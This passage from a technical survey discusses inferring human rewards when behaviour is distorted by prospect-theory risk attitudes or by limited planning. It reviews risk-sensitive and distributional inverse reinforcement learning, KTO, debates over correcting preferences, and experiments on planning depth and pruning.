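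| 100 for certain, or toss for 300 or nothing | Toss | Toss |

Curvature, by contrast, can't be identified as a distortion from choices alone. When payoffs are printed on the options, an observer can plot how much each sum counts in the person's choices, and the curve may bend. The bend is a distortion only if the printed payoff is the reward. Kwon and colleagues could assume this for their games because they had defined the points as the reward. Outside a game, the second 100 dollars may do a person less good than the first, in which case the exponent of 0.88 is part of her reward and not a distortion of it.

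Even the other two tests identify a distortion only if we assume something about what the person may reasonably care about. A switch between the two coin tosses shows that she does not value final sums consistently, but she may mind losing things, with losses being part of her reward.

### Learning the distortion from a known reward

CPT covers single gambles, so an IRL method has to decide where in a sequence of rewards the distortion applies. This choice matters because someone who applied the median value function to each payment separately would value two payments of 50 dollars at 62.5 in total, but one payment of 100 dollars at 57.5.

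Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to surprises. Their model of the person builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action and corrects it after every step. The correction depends on the temporal difference, which is how much better the step turned out than the estimate had implied:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

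Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction α of y to the old estimate. The risk-sensitive version first passes y through a value function v of the kind used in prospect theory:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,v(y) - v_0\,]$$

The constant v₀ is an acceptance level, which Ratliff and Mazumdar set to zero in their experiments. The person's expectation is then the reference point, so a result above it counts as a gain and one below it as a loss.

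Suppose that in the gamble on 130 dollars, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, with no curvature and no probability weighting. If the person's current estimate for the gamble is 90, a win is a gain of 40 and a miss is a loss of 90, which counts as 202.5. The average correction is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 202.5 = −8.5, so the estimate falls. It settles at 83.2, where the average correction is zero. That is less than a certain 100, so this person refuses the gamble too, and loss aversion alone explains it. She behaves as if the chance of winning were 64 percent. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that with two possible events their model can also capture distorted probabilities. However, this version makes a 20 percent chance look like 10 percent, so it would not reproduce the overweighting of small chances in CPT.

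The usual power function causes a technical problem. With an exponent below one, its slope becomes infinite at the reference point, which is where the surprises end up as the estimates improve. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift the curve by a small constant ε, so that for gains

$$v(y) = k_+\,(y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_+} - k_+\,\epsilon^{\zeta_+}$$

with a mirrored formula for losses. The coefficients k set the weight of gains and losses, and the exponents ζ set the curvature. They prove that the estimates converge for this function if rewards are bounded.

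To recover the parameters from behaviour, their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Start from a guess at the k and ζ values.
2. Apply the update rule until the Q values stop changing.
3. Turn the Q values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Measure how improbable the recorded actions are under these probabilities.
5. Work out how each parameter affects the Q values, by solving a second equation of the same recursive form, and move the parameters in the direction that makes the record more probable.

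The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the algorithm runs it from five random starting points and keeps the best result. The observer supplies the true rewards throughout, so the algorithm infers how a person distorts a known reward but does not infer what she wants.

They first tested it on a grid where an artificial agent moves in its chosen direction 93 percent of the time and otherwise slips in one of seven other directions. One kind of final square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1, while the squares along the way give +0.1 or −0.1. They gave agents five risk profiles, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and recorded 1,000 journeys for each. They measured error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. With the shifted value function, the average error was between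 0.010 and 0.013, and the inferred agent's most probable path always matched the true agent's.

A second test deliberately fitted an exponential value function to an agent with a prospect-theory one. An exponential function cannot bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. The error rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the most probable path was still correct, so a good match in behaviour is weak evidence that an observer has found the right distortion.

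The other test concerned passengers who can take a ride at once or wait for the surge price to fall. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated travel times and price changes from data for Washington, D.C., but simulated the passengers' decisions. The reward for riding was the passenger's satisfaction, which declined as she waited, minus the fare. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, and more loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride than to wait.

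In the journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) kept only the grid experiments and replaced the convergence theorem with a weaker one that holds only with high probability. They list estimating the reference point as an open question. This is a serious gap for modelling real people, because a shifted reference point can reverse a choice.

### Inferring costs and attitudes to risk together

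Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, object that Ratliff and Mazumdar's approach requires the observer to choose the form of the distortion in advance. They start instead from general conditions on how a person assesses an uncertain cost. A coherent risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfies four axioms:

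- If one option costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its assessed risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain cost to every outcome raises the assessment by exactly that cost.
- Multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the assessment by the same number.
- The assessment of two costs combined is never higher than the sum of their separate assessments, so spreading risks cannot hurt.

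One example is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of outcomes, starting from the worst. If the share is half, the average for the gamble on 130 dollars covers the 20 percent chance of getting nothing and 30 percentage points of the 80 percent chance of winning. That average is 78 dollars, so a person who judges gambles this way takes the certain 100 dollars.

A theorem shows that every coherent risk measure amounts to a worst case over a set of probability distributions:

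$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Here Z is the cost and 𝒫 is the risk envelope, the set of distributions that the person guards against. She is risk-neutral if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, and she prepares for the worst outcome, however improbable, if 𝒫 contains every distribution.

The envelope can also model choices under ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays ten dollars. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, but an envelope from 40 to 60 percent red does, because either bet on the second urn then has a worst-case expected value of four dollars, compared with five for the first.

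Coherent risk measures differ from CPT in two ways that matter for inference. One is that they have no reference point. Under the second axiom, adding 100 dollars to every outcome never changes a choice, whereas in the earlier table CPT predicts that this change turns a refusal into an acceptance.

A fixed envelope also cannot produce the fourfold pattern if money itself is the reward. Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5 percent chance of winning 100 dollars at 14 dollars, so the lowest probability in the envelope would have to be 14 percent. The same student valued a 5 percent chance of losing 100 dollars at −8 dollars, so the highest would have to be 8 percent. The lowest can't exceed the highest, so a worst-case planner can't overweight both unlikely gains and unlikely losses. Coherence is a condition on sensible risk assessment, and CPT describes people who often violate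 it.

When the observer knows the costs, they can infer the envelope by starting with every possible distribution and ruling some out. Each recorded action, if it was optimal, limits the worst-case cost the person could have had in mind, and a linear program uses this limit to remove distributions from the set. This never removes any part of the true envelope. In a simulated problem with three possible disturbances, about 20 observations were enough to bring the remaining set close to the true envelope.

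The composition problem also arises when the costs are unknown. Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, so the recorded actions constrain only products of a probability and a cost weight. For example, a driver who keeps far back may think the car ahead is twice as likely to brake as it really is, or may mind a near miss twice as much.

Singh and colleagues treat each product of a probability and a weight as a single unknown. Because the probabilities sum to one, and so do the weights by convention, adding up the products that share a weight gives that weight, and adding up those that share a probability gives that probability. This separation is exact only if one set of probabilities and one set of weights could have generated all the products, which the linear program does not enforce. In a simulation with 200 observations, the estimated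 weights still clustered near the true ones.

For decisions that unfold over time, they replaced the elimination method with a maximum-likelihood fit and tested it on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked (30 percent probability each) or changed lanes (10 percent). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They used one minute of driving for training and another for testing. The comparison model had the same cost features and planning horizon but used the true probabilities.

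Allowing for risk reduced the error in the predicted gap between the cars for all ten participants, by between 2.6 and 22.0 percent. The error fell most for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. In the inferred envelope, the chance of braking ranged from roughly 50 to 85 percent, while the true chance was 30 percent. For a driver who kept about three car lengths away and seemed risk-neutral, the two models predicted almost equally well.

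The inferred preferences also changed, but not for every participant. For the most cautious driver, the cost weights were nearly the same under both models. For another participant, the weight on falling too far behind nearly tripled, from 0.23 under the risk-neutral model to 0.64 under the risk-sensitive one, even though both models used the same driving data and features.

There is no independent record of the drivers' preferences to show which weight is right. The envelopes are also hard to interpret, because a driver who had seen only a minute or two of manoeuvres could simply have been wrong about how often the leader braked. Singh and colleagues attribute some of their model's errors on the cautious driver to slight overfitting, which using more than a minute of data might correct.

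### When the reward itself is random

In both methods so far, the reward or cost of a given outcome is a fixed number. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) lets this number vary from one occasion to the next and infers its whole distribution. An observer who matches only average returns can't learn how much a reward varies, since the variation leaves the average unchanged.

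They compare distributions by stochastic dominance, checked at every quantile. The reward distribution should make the demonstrator's returns dominate those of any imitator, so the algorithm penalises each quantile v at which the imitator does better:

$$\int_0^1 \left[F_{\text{imitator}}^{-1}(v) - F_{\text{demonstrator}}^{-1}(v)\right]_+ dv$$

The subscript plus means that negative differences are set to zero. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward distribution and training the imitator to maximise a distortion risk measure. Such a measure reweights cumulative probabilities much as CPT does, but it has no reference point. Conditional value at risk is one example.

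The researcher chooses this risk measure beforehand, which supplies the outside information needed under the composition argument. In the first experiment, a risk-averse artificial agent could go to a reliable goal or to one whose reward averaged 1 with a variance of 1. It went to the reliable goal in nine of ten recorded journeys. With a risk-averse imitator, the method recovered the high variance at the other goal, while a Bayesian method that matched only averages missed it. But a risk-neutral agent might avoid the same goal if the average reward there were lower, and an observer could not tell from the nine journeys alone which agent had made them.

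The method also did well on simulated robots that had a 10 percent chance of a large penalty when they moved too fast or tilted too far. With ten demonstrations from a running robot, the imitator trained by this method scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for direct copying of actions. Wu and colleagues had trained the demonstrators in these tests to be risk-averse, so the attitude to risk assumed in the method was correct.

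The only data from living subjects came from mice that explored an arena while a sensor recorded dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards inferred from 159 behaviour sequences correlated with the dopamine signal at about 0.3, and a skewed reward distribution fitted best. Wu and colleagues call this the first demonstration that an inferred reward distribution reasonably resembles the dopamine one. However, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. It is also unclear whether dopamine measures the true reward or the reward as the mouse perceives it.

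### Prospect theory in language-model training

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced prospect theory to the training of language models on human judgements of their answers. Its training objective, named after Kahneman and Tversky, needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. The common alternative, direct preference optimisation, needs pairs of answers with the better one marked.

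In KTO, the implied reward r of an answer is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the model's answers. The value of a desirable answer is

$$v = \lambda_D \, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and β sets how quickly it levels off. For an undesirable answer, r and z change places and a separate coefficient λ_U applies. Training raises the value of both kinds, so desirable answers become more probable and undesirable ones less. The S-curve flattens for large gains and large losses, as the value function in prospect theory does. KTO matched or exceeded preference-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

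This success is weak evidence of how the people who label answers perceive rewards. Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed the shape of the value function in advance instead of estimating it from people's choices. Developers can use the two λ coefficients to offset unequal numbers of good and bad examples, so the coefficients need not represent loss aversion. A flattening curve also makes training less sensitive to extreme or mislabelled examples, which would help regardless of the labellers' psychology.

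KTO has no probability weighting. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh added it in *Humanline* (2025). They argue that people have a distorted sense of how likely a model is to give each answer. When they selected training data to mimic this distortion, models trained on a fixed collection of answers matched models trained on freshly generated ones.

Both papers use prospect theory to train a model to produce what people value as they perceive it, whereas an observer who wants the undistorted reward would use the theory to remove the distortion. Neither paper addresses whether the perception should be corrected.

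### The case for correction and the inner rational agent

Medical researchers have faced this question for decades. To find out how bad a chronic condition is, they may ask a patient to imagine a treatment that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills her. They raise or lower p until she can't choose between taking the treatment and living with the condition. Expected utility theory then gives life with the condition a value of p, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

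Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker argued in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001) that such answers are biased. The patient treats her present condition as the reference point, so death is a loss and a cure is a gain, and she distorts the odds as well. If she is indifferent at p, the corrected value is

$$U = \frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p) + \lambda\, w^{-}(1-p)}$$

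For a patient who demands a 90 percent chance of a cure, the uncorrected value is 0.90, and the value corrected with the 1992 median parameters is 0.65. A health service would count a cure as a gain of 0.10 for each year of life if it used the uncorrected value, and 0.35 if it used the corrected one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues accept prospect theory as a description of how people answer and expected utility as the standard for deciding well. They reason that an adviser should remove the known biases from the patient's answers before using them, because she wants a good decision. In their experiment, the correction removed a discrepancy between two ways of asking that should have given the same values. That is good evidence that the formula captures something systematic in the answers, but it doesn't show that patients would accept 0.65 as their own valuation. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed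 the correction for cases where the adviser cannot go back to the patient and resolve the inconsistencies with her.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the reasoning behind such corrections in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). In their view, it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes before they become actions. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They imagine a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when the cake is in front. His reasoning would then contain no error to correct, yet he would have no single preference between cake and fruit.

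If they are right, the difficulty for IRL goes beyond identifiability. The composition argument assumes that a true r exists but behaviour does not reveal it. On their view, r may not exist for some choices, in which case no outside information could supply it.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. An adviser can ask what someone would prefer without a particular mistake, and use the answer as a guide to what is good for her. This answers the objection about psychology, and it works well when the mistake can be recognised independently, as with a misread number. It works less well for probability weighting and loss aversion, which persist when people know the odds and payoffs exactly. To call those mistakes, an adviser needs a standard of correct choice, which is itself in dispute.

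### A gamble on someone else's behalf

Suppose an assistant manages small sums for a woman whose choices all fit CPT with the median parameters. It can accept a coin toss for her that wins $200 or loses $100, an average gain of $50. She would refuse the toss because its prospect value is −14. An assistant that corrects for her loss aversion and probability weighting, but keeps her curved value function for money, would value the toss at +24 and accept it.

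The case for accepting is strong if the offer comes often. Over 100 such tosses, the chance of losing money overall is below one in a thousand. A loss-averse person who looks at the total would want the whole series, even though she would refuse each toss on its own. The assistant can show her the odds for the whole series and ask whether she wants it. If she agrees, the assistant can act on her considered choice without a theory of her inner reward.

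A single toss is harder, because if she loses, she has 100 dollars less and an assistant that did something she would have refused. The loss might hurt less than her choices imply. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) found in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* that people expected a gambling loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but that actual losses had less emotional impact than they had predicted. This supports the correction if her later feelings are what matters, but less so if she needs the 100 dollars for rent or objects to anyone risking her money without asking.

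The assistant could also describe the offer as a choice between a certain 100 dollars and a toss for 300 or nothing, and she would then accept the bet. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use expected utility to decide which answer counts. Infante and colleagues think she may have no underlying preference. If she sees the two answers side by side and still gives both, the assistant has no corrected reward that she would recognise as her own, and it is safer not to bet her money unless she has authorised it.

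## Limited computation: correct values, incomplete planning

A chess player who overlooks a forced win eight moves long still wants to win. If someone shows her the moves, she will agree she should have played them. Loss aversion, by contrast, can persist after a person has seen all the odds and payoffs.

In a computation-limited model, a person values each outcome at its true reward and uses the true probabilities, but acts before she has worked out where each action leads. A planning procedure turns a reward R and an inference budget b into action probabilities P(a | s; R, b). With a large enough budget, the procedure finds the best action. By contrast, a gambler who follows cumulative prospect theory would arrive at the same distorted value however long she calculated. Computation-limited models differ in what they limit, such as the depth of a search, the number of situations a person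 examines, her rounds of reasoning about other people, or the effort of departing from a habit.

### Search to a fixed depth

The simplest planner looks k steps ahead and guesses the rest. For each action, she finds the sequence of moves that maximises

$$Q_k(s,a) = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_{k-1} + \gamma^k\,\hat{V}(s_k)$$

where V̂ is her estimate of everything that follows step k. The cyclist who counted only two blocks had k = 2 and an estimate of zero, so if all blocks were alike to her, both roads came to −1.9. If she had estimated the rest from her remaining distance to home, the direct road would have come to 6.2 and the river road to 4.58, which are the correct values. An observer who wants to infer a person's depth therefore also has to assume something about her guess at the edge of the search.

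Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use a rule of this type for simulated agents in mazes with five exits. Each agent looks 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and estimates the value of each place it could reach, using the rewards at the exits and their distances from that place. These distances ignore walls, so an agent with a shallow search can walk into a dead end that a deeper search would have revealed.

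A short planning horizon differs from impatience. A low discount factor shrinks later rewards gradually, whereas a depth limit leaves the first k rewards unchanged and uses V̂ to estimate the value of everything after them. Kim and colleagues prove that cutting off the sum of rewards is not equivalent to lowering the discount factor.

### A budget of examined situations

People don't search every line to the same depth. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limit the number of situations a planner examines and let her decide where to look. Their planner uses a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each situation she could examine next, she adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The ordinary algorithm always examines the situation with the lowest total f. The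 noisy planner picks it with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-f/\tau}$$

where τ sets the amount of noise. At τ = 0.1, two situations with totals of 10.0 and 10.2 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

After examining each situation, the planner lapses with probability 1 − q, and she stops planning at the r-th lapse. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values used in most of the experiments, she examines 38 situations on average. She then heads for the last situation she selected, and plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens.

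This planner can fail permanently. In one game, a player moves through a maze to collect a gem, and each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on the nearest door in its direction, without noticing that she needed to collect two other keys first. A method that assumes people reach their goals cannot explain her moves, but a model in which she searches only briefly for a plan to reach the blue gem explains them well.

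Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal at several points in ten recordings, six of which showed detours or failures. The probabilities inferred with the limited planner correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89. The correlation was only 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann model, even though this method was given the complete recordings in advance. In one recording, the player turned back to fetch a second key. The Boltzmann model assigns a fairly high probability to undoing a move by mistake, so the reversal changed the inferred probabilities little, and the wrong gem remained more probable than the right one.

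The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Three quarters of the way through a recording in the gem game, the method ranked the right goal first in 74 percent of cases. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did so in 33 percent, which is chance level for three gems. But the ordinary method failed because it could not solve a game this large in the computing time available, and the version of it that saw the recordings in advance reached 80 percent. The suboptimal recordings also came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. A test with five real players is more informative about people. In that test, the method found the goal in 79 percent of cases in the gem game and 73 percent in a word game with blocks. In all these tests, the method chose from a short list of goals and did not infer a general reward.

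*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a later version of the model, in which the planner updates her action values a little at every step through a limited search and then chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula. The Boltzmann noise applies to the values she has computed so far, not to the true ones.

### Levels of reasoning about other people

A person can also stop early when the outcome depends on what someone else thinks. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick one of two colour patches, one plainly purple and the other a bluish purple that people could call "blue" or "purple". A literal listener who hears "purple" picks either patch with equal probability. A speaker who thinks one level ahead chooses each word in proportion to the probability that this listener will pick the right patch. She always says "purple" for the plainly purple patch, but for the bluish one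 she says "blue" with probability 0.67 and "purple" with probability 0.33.

A listener who expects such a speaker applies Bayes' theorem and, on hearing "purple", picks the plain patch with probability 0.75. If both reason one level further, the probability rises to 0.83. An observer inferring which patch the speaker meant would therefore give the plain one a probability of 0.50, 0.75 or 0.83, depending on how many rounds of reasoning the observer attributes to the speaker.

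Jacob and colleagues use a model of this kind, called rational speech acts, and treat the number of rounds as the inference budget. Economists apply the same idea to strategic games and call it level-k reasoning.

### A price on departing from the default

Another approach does not describe any planning procedure. It assumes that a person has a default policy π₀, such as a habit or a clinical guideline, and that departing from it takes effort. Let π(a) be the probability with which she takes action a, and Q(a) its true value. She chooses π to maximise her expected value minus a cost:

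$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between her policy and the default. It is zero if she follows the default, and 1/θ is the price she pays for each unit of it. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\theta Q(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'}\pi_0(a')\,e^{\theta Q(a')}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

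$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \log Z\right]$$

Putting this into F cancels the default and leaves

$$F(\pi) = \frac{1}{\theta}\left[\log Z - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}\right]$$

Only the last sum depends on π. It is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. Her best policy is therefore π*.

If the default is uniform, π₀ has the same value for every action and cancels from π*, which becomes the Boltzmann formula. Noisy rationality can therefore describe a person who makes the best use of a limited capacity for deliberation. Suppose two actions have values 2 and 1, the penalty weight is 1 and the default is uniform. Always choosing the better action has an expected value of 2 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 1.31. Choosing at random has an expected value of 1.5 and no penalty. The Boltzmann policy,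 which chooses the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, has an expected value of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11. Its net value of 1.62 is the highest of any policy.

With an uneven default, unlike noisy rationality, the model can represent a person who usually chooses the worse action despite knowing both values exactly. If she habitually takes the worse action 90 percent of the time, the same calculation gives the better one a probability of only 0.23. An observer who assumed a uniform default would conclude that she valued the worse action more, by about 1.2.

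*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) derives the same rule for sequences of decisions, where Q also includes a penalty for later deliberation. Maximum-entropy agents are the special case with a uniform default.

The Boltzmann formula has a serious gap as an account of limited computation, because its penalty for departing from the default does not depend on how hard the good option is to find. If a chess player can win with a mate in one move or a mate in eight, both first moves have the same value and, under a uniform default, the same probability. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one instead, although the best route to the orange star has not become longer. The Boltzmann formula predicts the same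 choice probabilities in both mazes.

Some researchers let θ fall in difficult situations, but the observer then needs some model of the search to tell which situations are difficult. Jacob and colleagues therefore put the budget on the search itself in their latent inference budget model (L-IBM).

### Inferring a person's limits when the reward is known

Jarrett and colleagues place these models in a general scheme they call inverse decision modelling. A forward planner turns parameters into behaviour, and an inverse planner infers parameters from behaviour. The investigator chooses which parameters to fix as a standard and which to infer. Ordinary IRL infers the reward and fixes the rest by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, or perfectly rational apart from noise. An investigator who can specify the reward may instead fix it and infer in what way and how far a doctor's decisions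 fall short of maximising it.

Their worked example, inverse bounded rational control, has a separate price for each of three things:

- α is the price of departing from a default policy, and corresponds to 1/θ above.
- β is the price of holding a view of the world that departs from the evidence. A low positive β produces optimism and a negative one pessimism.
- η is the price of surprising changes in belief.

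A high α keeps the person's choices close to the default, and η changes how much evidence she requires before she decides. Only β distorts how she interprets the evidence. The rule for β has the same exponential form as the rule for actions, so an optimist gives extra probability to worlds in which she expects to gain more. A penalty on information processing can therefore produce distorted probabilities as well as noisy choices.

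In the main demonstration, simulated doctors repeatedly test a patient and then declare him healthy or ill. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 percent of the time. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. A neutral doctor declares illness after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of illness is 93 percent. Two biased doctors tend to stop after two, when the probability is 84 percent. One is optimistic and reads too much into each result, while the other interprets the results correctly but requires less evidence.

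Jarrett and colleagues first used Bayesian IRL to estimate how much each doctor cared about a wrong diagnosis relative to a correct one. The ratio was 2.70 for the optimist and 2.60 for the other doctor, each with a margin of about 0.3. The doctors therefore look identical, and both appear to care less about errors than the true ratio of 3.60 implies. The researchers then fixed the reward at its true value and used inverse bounded rational control, which recovered the doctors' different biases from 1,000 simulated records for each.

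The demonstration shows how a misspecified human model leads researchers to mistake a bias for a preference. But Jarrett and colleagues generated the records with the same model they used to interpret them, and they gave the method the correct reward from the start. They claim only that the doctor behaves as if she had these parameters, not that the parameters describe how she thinks.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, where clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The inferred β was 3.86 for all patients, but 602 for carriers of a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They read the higher numbers as growing caution about these groups. However, optimism in their model depends on 1/β, which is 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002 for each of the three groups, so the clinicians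 were close to neutral in all three and the differences between the groups hardly matter. The estimates also depend on assumed rewards of −1 for each scan and 2.5 for reaching 90 percent certainty. If a clinician found scans more burdensome than that, the same decisions would imply a different β.

### When nearby actions take less effort

KL divergence does not depend on how similar two actions are. Suppose a player in an economic game has always contributed 20 tokens to a common pool, so her default gives every other amount zero probability. The penalty for switching to 19 tokens is then infinite, as is the penalty for switching to none.

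Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose to measure the cost by the Wasserstein distance instead. If we picture the default as piles of sand on a row of actions, this is the least work it takes to rearrange the piles into the new policy:

$$I_W = \min_T \sum_i \sum_j d(i,j)^n\, T_{ij}$$

Here T is the amount of probability moved from action i to action j, d is the distance between them, and the exponent n is usually 1 or 2. With n = 1, moving all the probability from 20 tokens to 19 gives a value of 1, and moving it to zero gives 20.

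They illustrate the idea with an earlier experiment in which groups of four people played 20 rounds. Each player received 40 tokens a round and got back 0.4 tokens for every token she contributed, so she would have earned most by contributing nothing. Contributions declined over the rounds, but most people changed theirs by fewer than five tokens at a time.

A penalty on distance can explain such small steps, though not for every n. A selfish player gains 0.6 for each token she withdraws. If the penalty is the same for each token of distance, she withdraws everything when it is below 0.6 and nothing when it is above. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance, she withdraws three tokens. Neither penalty gives her a reason to contribute more than before, yet increases were roughly as common as decreases in the data. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh neither inferred a reward nor trained an artificial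 agent, so their proposal remains untested in IRL.

### Planning depth in the laboratory

If inference budgets are real, they should change with practice and time pressure while a person's goal stays the same. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied practice using a version of noughts and crosses in which two players compete to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so even a skilled player can benefit from looking further ahead.

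Researchers fitted a search model to people's moves and found that players searched deeper as they improved. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that, in this model, people with hours of practice average 636 rounds of search, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in an old debate about whether experts search further or recognise good positions more readily. It is hard to tell which from moves alone, because a better estimate V̂ can lead to the same moves as a deeper search. An earlier version of the study, by van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), offers useful support because it also checked the model against response times and eye movements.

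Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) studied time pressure in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. They compared 15 people who had two seconds for each response with 15 who had 0.7 seconds. Each person played about 400 rounds. The first choice in a round led to one of two places with a probability of 70 percent and to the other with 30 percent. A second choice then led, with the same odds, to one of four final places. Only one of these held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving.

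Keramati and colleagues proposed that people plan k steps and then use the value they remember from earlier rounds, which is the fixed-depth rule with habit in place of V̂. The depths predict different first choices after a rewarded round:

| Transitions in the rewarded round | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
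| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one step of planning followed by habit fitted the first choices best. The shallower strategy had significantly more weight in the group with less time. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the average weight of habit was 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. The groups were small, but the experimenters set the time limit, which makes this better evidence for a real limit on computation than a correlation would be. The results also count against models in which planners ignore everything beyond their horizon. The first step never brought a reward, so a person who looked one step ahead and counted the rest as zero would have had no preference between the two first choices.

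People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles in which people had to collect gems on a grid without crossing their own path. In some puzzles, always going to the nearest gem works, while in others the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead. Kim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that planning depth depends on what the task requires.

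### Searches that stop at a loss

Rewards can also affect where a person stops planning ahead. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. Every move brought a gain or a loss, and people had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. The largest gain was 140 for everyone, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. In the group with the 140 loss, people could always avoid that loss without earning less overall. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes included the largest loss because it led to a larger gain.

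In Huys and colleagues' model, a person's mental search stops with some probability after every move, and she counts any rewards or losses beyond that point as zero. If this probability is the same everywhere, it has the same average effect as a discount factor, so an observer could mistake unfinished planning for impatience. Huys and colleagues then allowed a separate stopping probability after a large loss. It was higher than the general one in 14 of 15 people in the group with losses of 70, 12 of 16 in the group with losses of 100, and 14 of 15 in the group with losses of 140. People pruned their searches after large losses no less when this cost them money than when it didn't.

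A model of complete planning predicted 77 percent of choices, and the best model with pruning predicted 91 percent. Some of the improvement came from another feature of the best model, an attraction to boxes that had led to rewards before. With one move left, people went to such a box about 40 percent of the time, losing 20 points when they could have gained 20.

Loss aversion could explain the same choices as pruning. Suppose a loss of 100 leads to a gain of 140. A person who stops planning at the loss values the sequence at −100 instead of +40, and so does a person who considers both outcomes but feels the loss as 240. The second person's loss-aversion coefficient would be 2.4, close to Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25. Huys and colleagues separated the explanations by fitting models that gave each size of gain and loss its own weight. People treated losses as about 1.4 times as important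 as equal gains, but pruning still improved the fit. Adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

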